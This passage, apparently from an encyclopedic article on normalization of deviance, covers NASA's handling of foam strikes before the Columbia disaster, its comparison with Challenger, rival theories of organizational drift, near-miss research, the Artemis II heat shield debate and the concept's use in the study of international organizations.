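Until 2002, NASA declared an In-Flight Anomaly whenever anyone noticed that the bipod ramp had lost foam. An office then had to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. After STS-7, the orbiter's managers met this requirement by reporting that they had repaired the tiles. By the early 1990s NASA was calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning work to do on the orbiter between flights. That label fit the damage foam had done so far, but it didn't account for what a larger piece might do if it hit a more vulnerable part of the orbiter.

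The two verdicts after STS-50, "accepted risk" and "not a safety-of-flight issue," contradicted each other. NASA defined an accepted risk as a known threat that it could not completely eliminate and considered unlikely to recur, and a problem that was not a safety-of-flight issue as one that posed no threat. Managers came to use the two phrases almost interchangeably.

By the time of STS-87, NASA had come to accept some foam shedding, though its specifications still allowed none. After that flight, engineers traced the extra shedding to a new chemical for making the foam, which NASA had adopted to reduce its use of chlorofluorocarbons. They sanded the foam thinner and added vent holes until shedding fell to what the program called an "acceptable level", roughly the level before STS-87.

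### What "in-family" meant

NASA called a problem "in-family" if people had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood" it. Managers could also approve performance outside the limits as in-family if it had happened before. An out-of-family problem was new or outside the expected range, and NASA's procedures required its engineers to investigate it with the contractor's engineers. Managers could close an in-family problem by pointing to the earlier cases.

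This is a sensible way to save effort if the earlier cases have been understood. NASA had seen foam loss many times but had never worked out its cause. Engineers had been venting trapped gas since 1990, and tests after the accident suggested that other mechanisms were at work. Foam loss therefore met only the part of the definition that required past experience, and managers relied on that part. Lawrence Mulloy had also treated experience as understanding when he cleared O-ring damage for flight because it was within NASA's "experience base".

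### STS-112 and a schedule without slack

On 7 October 2002, half a minute into STS-112, bipod foam hit a ring on one of the boosters and tore a dent three inches deep in its insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended an In-Flight Anomaly. At a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, the program gave the tank project an "action" instead, with orders to find the cause by 5 December. STS-113 was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped past the following flight as well, which was Columbia's STS-107. (Missions did not always fly in numerical order.)

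At the readiness review for STS-113, the tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, argued for flying. According to his slides, foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue, the ramp's design had not changed, experienced workers had applied the foam, and the probability of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The ramp's design had in fact changed. The Board pointed out that the last claim meant the next flight was as likely to lose foam as the earlier ones.

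NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramps would not shed foam again. Its staff counted only the flights since the last foam loss they knew of, which left out three earlier losses, and they included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed any. The agency's senior safety official challenged Smelser's argument, and the reviewers changed "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk" but required no change to the tank. Program rules required readiness reviews to discuss anomalies but not open "actions", and the documents for Columbia's review contained no discussion of the STS-112 foam.

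The International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA hoped to restore its credibility by launching a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. This required ten flights in less than sixteen months. Headquarters sent staff a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but workers told the Board there was. The Board believed the workers, but found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions, including the one about STS-112.

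### Columbia's sixteen days in orbit

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of bipod foam about 20 inches long hit its left wing at around 500 miles an hour. Based on engineers' estimates of its size, density and speed, the foam carried more than 12,000 foot-pounds of energy, about two million times the energy the designers had required the heat shield to withstand. Photo analysts noticed the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact.

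The contractor that ran shuttle operations, United Space Alliance, classified the strike as out-of-family. Under NASA's procedures, the engineers who studied it should have become a "Tiger Team" with defined powers and a checklist. They became the Debris Assessment Team instead, and no shuttle manager directed them. Meanwhile, managers compared the foam with the piece from STS-112, which was similar in size but had hit a booster rather than a wing. By 22 January a safety official was passing on word that the strike was in-family.

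Over the first weekend, a Boeing engineer estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for the depth to which a projectile penetrates a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ₁ are the projectile's length, diameter and density. V is its speed at right angles to the tile, V₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ₂ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had checked the formula against impact tests, so they had reason to trust it only within the range of those tests. The test projectiles had volumes of up to 3 cubic inches, and the Board estimated the piece of foam that hit Columbia at about 1,200. The engineer had used the program only twice before and had doubts about using it for Columbia.

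Crater still predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The team discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles and took no account of the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. For the reinforced carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, the team used a similar formula, based on tests with ice. It predicted that anything striking at more than 15 degrees would go through. In the one scenario where foam hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that foam was too light to penetrate. They were using experience with small or different projectiles to dismiss a warning about a much larger one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later established that the foam had breached a carbon panel.

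The engineers knew how uncertain their results were and wanted pictures of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided. NASA engineers and contractors made three separate requests for them. The photo analysts asked first, on 17 January. Four days later, a contractor's manager telephoned a senior NASA manager, and Rodney Rocha, the debris team's NASA co-chair, emailed his superiors in the engineering department to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

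On 22 January a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, asked a military liaison officer to start planning for pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then asked several colleagues whether anybody had a "requirement" for them. None did, but she had not asked the debris team. NASA withdrew the request within ninety minutes of making it. Ham also thought NASA could do nothing about any damage the pictures might reveal, although the Board later described a rescue that might have brought the crew home. The Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to learn how good the pictures would be or what they would cost.

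The debris team took the cancellation as a refusal. A contractor's manager had told Rocha's co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. To get pictures, they had to show that the wing was dangerously damaged, but they needed the pictures to find that out. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

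On 24 January the team presented its analysis to a crowded room and stressed the uncertainties. An hour later Don McCormack, who had heard the presentation, gave Ham's team a short spoken summary. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but reported no sign of a burn-through. Ham asked if the damage was only a turnaround issue, meaning a matter of repairs between flights, and McCormack said yes. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the foam.

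### The Board's comparison with Challenger

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used Vaughan's term for this history and quoted Feynman on O-ring erosion. In *History As Cause* (2003), its report's chapter on the two accidents, the Board added that the constraints on the agency had contributed to both losses and that the White House and Congress shared responsibility for them.

The closest match to Challenger is the reversed burden of proof. The Board found that managers required engineers to prove that the foam strike had made Columbia unsafe, and Boisjoly and Lund had described the same reversal in their testimony about the night before Challenger's launch. The reversal went further with Columbia, because the debris team had to prove danger just to get a photograph, while Thiokol's engineers had to prove it to stop a launch.

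The Board also counted the waivers on the shuttle's most critical parts, those whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. Of the 4,222 NASA listed, 3,233 were flying under waivers, and more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part, so the total does not measure how dangerous the shuttle was. It does suggest that waivers, like the one Weeks signed for the booster joint in 1983, were no longer exceptions.

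Columbia fits Vaughan's picture of rule-following less well than Challenger does, because the Board found several departures from procedure. Ham's team was supposed to meet every day during the mission but met five times in sixteen days. The program broke with its own practice by not declaring an anomaly after STS-112. Managers asked whether the requests for pictures had come through the proper channels, yet relied on informal advice from Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist who was not an expert on the carbon panels. Once people regard a hazard as routine, they may stop following the procedures meant for serious ones.

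### What the reforms after Challenger left in place

The pattern recurred with foam even though a presidential commission had publicly described it after Challenger. Foam involved a different part of the shuttle and many different people, so Challenger's badly designed joint and the small group responsible for it could not explain both accidents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore looked for causes that had persisted as the people changed, including tight budgets, schedule pressure and reliance on past success.

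The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA and independence from the programs it checked. NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986, but its head had no such authority, and the safety staff at the field centers still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized this arrangement in 1990, but it was still in place in 2003.

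In 1999 a NASA-commissioned review team found that the shuttle program was using past success to justify taking more risk. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, found that NASA still had no truly independent safety body with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. During Columbia's flight, safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but raised no objections.

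NASA had been more alert soon after Challenger. In December 1988 debris from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis during the launch of STS-27R. The next day Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robotic arm, and the commander thought Atlantis looked as if it "had been blasted by a shotgun". It landed safely with 707 dents and one tile missing. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, and managers sought neither of the alternatives, a spacewalk or military pictures. Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal reported that the Board had no confidence that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance".

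Columbia therefore adds to Vaughan's theory by showing that an organization can normalize deviance again after a public inquiry has explained how it happened the first time. It is weaker evidence that reform cannot work, because NASA never fully carried out the Rogers Commission's main recommendation on independent safety oversight. A later section covers the reforms made after 2003.

### Did hindsight join two different failures?

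O-rings and foam failed in different ways, and a skeptic could say the two cases look alike only in hindsight. Seal damage became more frequent, and cold made it worse, while foam came off at a fairly steady rate for two decades. Thiokol's engineers opposed Challenger's launch, but the engineers who reviewed Columbia's damage on 27 January agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue. Most of them still wanted pictures, and those who stayed worried were thinking mainly about the landing gear. The comparison also came partly from Vaughan, since she had worked for the Board.

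The Board nearly made a mistake of this kind itself. Five of the seven known bipod foam losses had happened on Columbia, and its members first thought NASA should have spotted the trend. They later realized that Columbia had carried a camera that photographed the tank on 26 of its 28 missions, compared with 14 of 30 for Discovery. The cluster probably appeared because Columbia's tank was photographed more often. The Board also called the STS-27R strike a "strong signal", but only "in retrospect", and that debris did not come from the tank.

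Other evidence was written down before Columbia was lost, so it does not depend on hindsight. The rule against debris predated the first flight, and in October 2002 the photo analysts had asked for a foam loss to be classified as an anomaly. On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, Ham emailed Dittemore that the case for flying STS-113 "was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the review of that case and had not questioned it. The next day she asked whether NASA could say that lost foam would never endanger an orbiter. Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle integration, answered "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the areas most at risk.

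These records show that people at NASA still knew foam could destroy an orbiter while the program treated each new strike as a repair job. The comparison with the O-rings depends on that change in NASA's standard for foam strikes, not on any physical likeness between foam and rubber seals. The records do not show that managers should have known the wing had a hole in it.

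## Telling normalization from learning, calculated risk and capture

Each shuttle investigation began after a crew had died, so the risk that NASA had accepted was clearly real. An organization that has relaxed a standard without having an accident is harder to judge. Its staff may be breaking their own rules, taking a gamble openly, deferring to an industry, or correcting a rule that was too strict. The remedies also differ. Prosecution may deter people who knowingly break a rule, but it does little to stop people who believe they are following one.

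### Other reasons why a standard slips

In deliberate rule-breaking, people know the rule and usually hide what they do. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run their full pollution controls only during the test. Barkett and colleagues contrast normalization with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly violate a safety rule if they expect to gain more than they lose. Concealment can help distinguish the two. Volkswagen hid its software from regulators, whereas Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the history of O-ring erosion in August 1985, while the shuttle was still flying.

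An organization takes a calculated risk when it identifies a hazard, weighs it against the gain and accepts it while still regarding it as dangerous. In 2009 NASA sent the shuttle Atlantis to repair the Hubble Space Telescope. The crew could not reach the space station from Hubble's orbit to take refuge if foam damaged their heat shield, so NASA kept a second shuttle ready on another launch pad to rescue them.

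The psychologist Irving Janis used "groupthink" for a close-knit group's tendency to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. His best-known example is the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers approved although some privately had misgivings. Groupthink happens among people who decide together, often within weeks, whereas NASA came to accept O-ring erosion over years, through documents that passed between several organizations. The silence at the end of Thiokol's call with NASA looks like groupthink, but the engineers had argued against the launch earlier that evening.

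Regulatory capture means a regulator has come to serve the industry it regulates. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. Boeing employees acting as FAA representatives had done much of the certification work, and congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. Barkett and colleagues treat this as normalization, arguing that decades of successful cooperation had replaced independent checks. Both explanations may be right. One way to tell them apart is to look at how the regulator handles an unfamiliar hazard. A captured regulator would tend to side with the company there too, while one that had only grown used to an old hazard would still object to a new one.

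Scott Snook, a former US Army officer who studied organizations, coined "practical drift" to describe how daily practice slowly moves away from written procedure. He studied the 1994 shootdown of two American helicopters by American fighters over northern Iraq, which killed 26 people. Each unit involved had adapted the rules to its own work but assumed that the others still followed the written ones. At NASA, by contrast, the paperwork changed along with the practice, through waivers and reviews.

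Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, describes a broader "drift into failure", in which organizations under competitive pressure make small adaptations that each make the next easier to justify. In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off California because a screw that controlled its tail had worn out for lack of grease. The airline had lengthened the interval between greasings in steps, and the FAA had accepted this. Drift of this kind can go on for years before anyone sees a warning sign such as a worn screw, whereas normalization, as Vaughan describes it, begins when somebody notices an anomaly and others find a reason to accept it.

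Charles Perrow, who disputed Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch, argued that some accidents are "normal" because certain systems are so complex and tightly linked that failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and contradictory instrument readings misled the operators about the state of the reactor. Barkett and colleagues add that the plant's staff had grown used to improvised workarounds. But the combination of faults that day was new to the operators, while NASA's engineers had seen eroded seals and falling foam many times.

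Normalization is hardest to tell apart from the justified loosening of a standard that was too strict. From the 1950s the FAA generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, a rule dating from the piston-engine era. In 1985 it began to let approved airlines fly them up to two hours away, because jet engines had proved far more reliable. An outsider would have seen roughly the same pattern as at NASA, with an old limit loosened after a good record while airlines wanted shorter routes.

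### What a clean record can prove

The shuttle had a good record too, with 24 flights and no crew lost before the Challenger accident in January 1986. Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four flights were too few to be much help in choosing between those estimates.

Suppose that every flight carries the same chance *p* of a loss, independent of the others. The chance of *n* clean flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest loss rate that is still compatible with 24 clean flights at the usual 95% level, set that expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

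*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So 24 clean flights ruled out only loss rates above about 11.7%, or roughly one flight in nine. The same formula gives the chance that a shuttle with any given loss rate would have produced NASA's record, and the number of clean flights needed to rule that rate out.

| True chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 clean flights | Clean flights needed to rule it out at 95% |
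|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | about 300,000 |

If the engineers were right, NASA still had a 79% chance of its record of no losses. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore have shifted only to about 56% for the managers and 44% for the engineers. At NASA's target of 24 flights a year, ruling out the engineers' estimate would have taken more than twelve years without a loss.

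The shuttle's full history was more informative, but it took two accidents to collect that evidence. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 67.5. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been correct, and about 39% if the engineers' estimate had been.

The formula's assumptions favour NASA. Risk varied between shuttle flights because the O-rings sealed worse in the cold, so a run of flights in mild weather was even weaker evidence about a launch at 36°F.

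An organization can learn much faster by counting the events that come before a disaster than by waiting for disasters. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of primary O-ring erosion on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger. That count puts the underlying rate of erosion between about 37% and 78%, and the design had allowed none. The aviation authorities who relaxed the one-hour rule likewise looked at in-flight engine shutdowns, which were frequent enough to measure. NASA's managers had good data on erosion, but they judged how dangerous it was by the record of flights without a disaster.

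### How people react to a near miss

Each flight that returned with a scorched seal was a near miss, which Catherine Tinsley and her colleagues define as a good outcome that depended on chance. Experiments suggest that many people treat such an outcome as a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

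In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. In one, everyone saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only some participants an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information were more likely to take the risk.

A sensible person might also become a little more confident after hearing that others had come through safely, since each safe outcome is some evidence. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that it did not account for the results. Participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the statistical chance of failure, and the feeling seems to have guided their choices. This would explain how NASA's staff could keep the O-ring joint in the most critical category on paper while worrying about it less.

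Near misses do not always make people less careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people to make decisions about a house in a hurricane's path, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig facing a storm. People took fewer precautions if they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more if they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. The wording of an incident report could therefore matter a good deal. Thiokol's statement that O-ring damage was "not desirable but is acceptable" encouraged readers to see the damage in the first way.

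The participants in these experiments made individual choices in scenarios and bore none of the consequences. The results support one part of Vaughan's account, that people tend to take reassurance from survival, but the experiments did not reproduce the years of meetings, budgets and reporting rules through which NASA turned that reassurance into policy.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

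Most evidence about whole organizations comes from case studies, and researchers usually choose the case after an accident. Barkett and colleagues accept that their three disasters show how normalization works, not how often it ends in failure. They also note that the full record becomes available only after the failure that the theory predicts.

The evidence lacks a comparison with cases in which an organization accepted an anomaly and suffered no harm. NASA alone must have had hundreds, since thousands of the shuttle's critical items flew under waivers and very few of those hazards ever destroyed anything. If nine in ten organizations that suffer disasters had a history of accepting warning signs, but eight in ten safe organizations did too, finding such a history should hardly raise anyone's concern. Nobody has measured the real proportions.

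The review by Sedlar and colleagues does not fill the gap, although Barkett and colleagues cite it as consistent evidence from every sector examined. The reviewers searched four databases in February 2021 for phrases such as "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization". They found 147 papers and kept 33, of which 14 concerned health care. Because most of the literature was conceptual, they did not score the papers for quality and relied instead on their presence in academic databases. They also excluded papers that did not use the concept. They could therefore identify themes that recur when researchers apply Vaughan's idea, such as production pressure and a lack of bad consequences, but could not find industries where the idea failed.

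Many of the examples are also closer to Snook's practical drift than to the shuttle. Clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the end of an operation to save time, and firefighters skip safety checks before they enter a damaged building. In both cases the written procedure stays the same, but people stop following it. Some have good reasons, because the procedure is badly designed or delays urgent care, and then the right response may be to change the rule. A closer match to NASA is the finding that, on some rail journeys, drivers pass one cautionary signal after another without ever reaching a clear one. The signal still works, but it no longer alerts the driver to anything unusual.

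### Orion's heat shield, before and after the flight

A fairer test would be a case where people alleged normalization before they knew the outcome. One such case is Artemis II, the April 2026 NASA mission that took four astronauts around the Moon with a type of heat shield that had already shed material.

Orion, the crew capsule of NASA's Artemis program, first flew around the Moon in 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I flight, and came back with chunks missing from its heat shield. The shield is made of blocks of a material called Avcoat, which are supposed to char and wear away evenly. Orion had made a "skip" entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises and descends again. NASA concluded that the blocks had not been permeable enough, so gas built up inside them during the entry and cracked them.

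The shield for Artemis II was already on its capsule. According to Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who served on the independent review team, it had no permeable areas, compared with about 6% on Artemis I. NASA kept it, changed the flight path to reduce the skip and planned a more permeable shield for later missions. In *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*, Wattles reported for CNN that Olivas called the Artemis II shield "a deviant heat shield" but supported the flight, and that Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, called the risk moderate rather than low. In The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (2026), Paul Hill, who chaired the review team, said the mission would be "as safe now as it's ever been".

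Charles Camarda, a heat-shield specialist who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, thought the Artemis II plan was crazy. The Space Review's *Normalization of deviance* applied Vaughan's phrase to the decision before the launch. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda (2026) wrote that a meeting at NASA headquarters on 8 January opened with the agency's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, declaring the decision final. He also wrote that he had not been allowed to present his case and that NASA had redacted almost all of the review team's report.

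His technical objection recalls Columbia. To predict cracking in a shield 16.5 feet wide, NASA's engineers used a program calibrated on samples four to six inches across. The program could estimate when a crack would start but not how far it would grow. In Columbia's case, engineers had similarly used the Crater formula on a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than any in its tests. Olivas replied that the new program had matched laboratory results and correctly reproduced the conditions that cracked the Artemis I shield.

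The composite structure beneath the Avcoat was also somewhat like the second O-ring. Scotti pointed out that it had briefly survived re-entry temperatures in tests, although NASA had not designed it as a backup. Olivas said NASA was not relying on it.

Both sides made predictions before the landing. Howard Hu, who managed the Orion program, told National Geographic (*Artemis II's last test*) to expect some loss of charred material, "but not to the magnitude we saw in Artemis I". Camarda calculated that 40 to 45% of the medium and large pieces had come off Artemis I during the first burst of heating, before the capsule rose again. He therefore expected that changing the trajectory "would do little" to prevent the damage, although NASA had not shown him the new flight path.

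Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. In October NASA (2026) reported nine spots of char loss on its heat shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and said the result agreed with its predictions.

The crew's survival is very weak evidence that the decision was sound. By the formula used for the shuttle, one clean flight rules out only loss rates above 95%, and Camarda himself had thought the crew would probably get home. The number of damaged spots is much better evidence. The second shield was less permeable than the first, so without the new trajectory it should have done worse. It did about eleven times better, which supports NASA's explanation of the damage and counts against Camarda's forecast. But the comparison rests on one flight of each kind, and it doesn't show how much margin the crew would have had if NASA had been wrong.

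The decision therefore looks more like a calculated risk, informed by real learning, than like the acceptance of O-ring erosion or foam loss. NASA looked for a cause before flying again, changed the flight to deal with it and predicted a result that could have turned out wrong. After the foam loss on STS-112, by contrast, it justified flying by arguing that the chance of another loss was no higher than before. NASA also still treats the old heat shield as defective. Ed Pope, a heat-shield specialist and critic of the flight, told Scientific American for *Heat shield worries resurface as the Artemis II moon mission nears reentry* that the new design for Artemis III amounted to admitting a known risk. He meant this as criticism, but the redesign is also evidence against normalization, because an organization that has normalized a hazard no longer sees a reason to remove it.

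The safe landing does not show whether Camarda's account of how NASA treated dissent is accurate. Schedule and cost also played a part. Pam Melroy, who oversaw the investigation as NASA's deputy administrator, told Wattles that program managers sometimes have to trade cost, schedule and performance against one another. Camarda most feared that a safe flight would convince NASA's leaders that their way of making decisions was sound. Olivas, who disagreed with him about the launch, shared this worry. "Sometimes we get lucky," he said, and people then mistake the luck for skill.

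### Evidence that exists before a disaster

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that uses successive versions of an organization's safety policy and does not depend on an accident. A researcher would record whether each revision made the policy stricter or more permissive, and compare the revision dates with those of new safety information and of competitive events, such as a rival's launch. If the organization is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information. If it is normalizing deviance, they should follow competitive events, and the wording should grow more permissive over time.

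The O-ring joint shows how the test might work. Marshall gave the joint a more severe rating in 1982 after new tests, which looks like learning. Then, a week before a flight, headquarters waived the requirement that came with the rating. That looks more like production pressure, though the official who signed the waiver denied that the flight was the reason.

Barkett and colleagues call their test partial, and it has at least three weaknesses. First, competition and safety information often arrive together. Airlines wanted the one-hour rule relaxed for commercial reasons, and the engine data also justified relaxing it. Second, learning can loosen a standard as well as tighten it, although Barkett and colleagues expect it to leave thresholds "qualified or strengthened". Third, an organization under constant pressure may relax its rules gradually, without any particular competitive event beforehand.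 A researcher who looked only at dates could therefore mistake an honest correction for normalization, or miss a slow decline.

Other signs can help, and an organization's own files should contain most of them.

| Evidence | An organization that is learning | An organization that is normalizing deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Compares a new anomaly with the original requirement, or with a new one that it has justified separately | Compares it with the last anomaly it accepted |
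| Cause | Can explain the anomaly and has tested the explanation | Can say only that it has happened before |
| Predictions | States a limit in advance and reconsiders its case when a result exceeds it | Finds a reason why the result does not count |
| Closed problems | Usually closes a problem after fixing it | Often closes a problem by writing a justification |
| Direction of change | Sometimes tightens a standard after an incident that did no harm | Moves almost always towards the looser standard |

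A failed prediction is especially useful because people must then choose whether to stop or continue. When a nozzle joint lost nearly twice as much rubber as Thiokol's supposed maximum, engineers found an explanation and the flights continued. If NASA had written down beforehand that any erosion beyond the limit would stop the shuttle, the same measurement would have been much harder to explain away.

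A fall in reported anomalies is more ambiguous. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Dillon, Tinsley and two co-authors found that anomaly reports declined as missions accumulated before each shuttle accident. The researchers suggested that staff had stopped regarding some events as anomalies, but reports would also fall if a program were fixing its problems. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the physical events had become rarer. Launch photographs showed that foam loss had not become less common.

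## The concept in the theory of international organizations

Three years after Vaughan's book on Challenger, the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore brought her term into the study of world politics with *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), an article about why organizations that governments set up for a purpose so often work against it. They pointed out that international organizations often fail repeatedly "without punishment much less dismantlement", and they looked for reasons inside the organizations. Most scholars at the time treated bodies like the United Nations as tools that states build to serve their own interests, and assumed that states would shut down a body that stopped being useful.

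### Power from rules and expertise

Barnett and Finnemore started from Max Weber, the German sociologist who described bureaucracy as a modern form of authority. In Weber's account, people submit to officials because officials apply general rules rather than their own wishes. Officials also know things that outsiders, including the politicians who are supposed to direct them, do not. Barnett and Finnemore argue that these advantages give an international organization power of its own, and that it gains more power by appearing neutral and technical. The World Bank's expertise, for example, has given it more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest.

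Organizations use this power partly by sorting people and events into categories. The UN refugee agency's working definition of a refugee helps determine who gets protection and who counts as an economic migrant. An inspectorate has similar power when it decides which facts count as a violation.

Rules and specialization can also turn staff away from their mission. Rules make an organization's responses predictable, but staff may keep following them after they no longer serve their purpose. Specialists can handle problems that generalists can't, but they may notice less of what lies outside their field.

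Barnett and Finnemore call behaviour "dysfunctional" if it undermines an organization's stated goals, and call dysfunctional behaviour "pathological" if the organization's own bureaucratic culture causes it. A body that fails because a powerful member blocks it is therefore dysfunctional but not pathological. Barnett and Finnemore describe five mechanisms that can produce pathologies.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
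|---|---|---|
| Irrationality of rationalization | Procedures become ends in themselves | UN officials hold elections in war-torn countries because elections signal success, even when the vote may do harm |
| Bureaucratic universalism | Staff apply general rules where local conditions make them unsuitable | The International Monetary Fund (IMF) prescribes budget cuts in the Asian financial crisis, although the governments had not overspent |
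| Normalization of deviance | Exceptions to a rule become routine | The refugee agency lowers its barriers to sending refugees home |
| Insulation | Staff get little feedback and come to trust their own picture of the world | A World Bank report describes a Lesotho that historians would hardly recognize, with problems the Bank knows how to solve |
| Cultural contestation | Divisions with different values pull in different directions | In Bosnia, the UN's commitment to neutrality clashes with its duty to protect civilians |

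Barnett and Finnemore expanded the article into a book, *Rules for the World* (2004), with case studies of the IMF, the UN refugee agency and the UN Secretariat during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. In the book, they also give more weight to delegated tasks and moral standing as sources of an organization's authority. In the Rwandan case, they argue that UN officials had come to see neutrality and the consent of the warring parties as conditions for acting, so staying out seemed proper to them.

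### From exception to routine

Barnett and Finnemore's version of normalization of deviance begins with a rule that guards against accidents or bad decisions. Circumstances change, and officials decide to depart from the rule in one case after working out that this would not create too much risk. They make further exceptions, which gradually become normal procedure. At the start, time t1, officials seriously debate whether the practice is too dangerous. By a later time, tn, officials treat it as normal. Because of staff turnover, the people making decisions at tn may not know that anyone ever objected.

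Turnover matters less in the O-ring case, because Leon Ray, who had objected to the joint in 1977, was still working on it in 1985. An organization can therefore normalize a hazard while it still employs people who remember the original objection.

Barnett and Finnemore also changed the meaning of the term. The officials they describe know they are bending a rule, whereas most of the people in Vaughan's account thought they were following the rules, even as the standard they applied changed. The two versions overlap, because a waiver like NASA's for the booster joint is a calculated exception, although nobody had decided to allow the first erosion.

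The difference affects how an outsider could detect the process. If officials are making exceptions, an auditor can compare their decisions with the rulebook and see whether exceptions are becoming more common. But once the organization rewrites the rule to match the practice, the same comparison will show full compliance. If the standard has changed through properly conducted reviews, the auditor may find compliance from the beginning. The auditor would then need a written record of the original standard and predictions, especially once the people who remember them have left.

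### The refugee agency and voluntary return

Barnett and Finnemore wrote in 1999 that they knew of no study of normalization of deviance in an international organization's decisions. They offered one example, from the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees. Refugee law bars governments from returning people to places where they would face persecution, a principle called nonrefoulement. Before 1980 the agency regarded returning home as one of three lasting solutions for refugees, along with staying in the host country and moving to a third country. It insisted that any return be safe and voluntary. It later weighed nonrefoulement against other goals, such as peace building, in its manuals and its executive committee's resolutions. Barnett and Finnemore concluded that small departures had added up and that involuntary returns had become more frequent.

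Barnett interviewed officials in Geneva and described the change more fully in Forced Migration Review's *UNHCR and the ethics of repatriation*. A return had once counted as voluntary only if the refugees agreed to it because they no longer felt in danger. The agency then developed a looser concept, "voluntariness", which did not require their consent if conditions in their country had appreciably improved or seemed likely to. The agency also reorganized itself so that its regional offices, which tended to favour return, no longer reported directly to the division that defended refugees' legal rights. Barnett asked one official how far the agency would go. The official set the limit at physically forcing people to return, although Barnett thought that many of the official's colleagues would have set a stricter one.

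A review hosted on UNHCR's website gives two examples of controversial returns, those of Rohingya refugees from Bangladesh to Myanmar in the early 1990s and of Rwandans from Zaire and Tanzania a few years later. It quotes Barnett's judgement that voluntariness was "pushed to its absolute limits, possibly beyond recognition" in these cases, so on this point it does not independently confirm his finding. It also mentions other studies and evaluations that questioned how voluntary refugees' returns had been.

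The case fits the theory only in part, because the agency's staff had not forgotten the old standard. It looks more like a contested change of policy than a standard that slipped unnoticed. The official in Geneva agreed that the agency had moved away from its original principles, and he defended the change. His colleagues were openly divided between those who put refugee law first and pragmatists who wanted to work with governments. The pragmatists had a serious argument, since refugees are sometimes safer at home than in a camp, and ideal conditions for their return might never come.

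Normalization better describes what came afterwards. Barnett writes that practices that might have seemed a gross departure in the 1960s became the norm, and that staff came to defend them on moral grounds. But to decide whether the agency had corrected a rule that was too strict, we would need to know how the people it sent home fared, and Barnett and Finnemore's example does not cover that.

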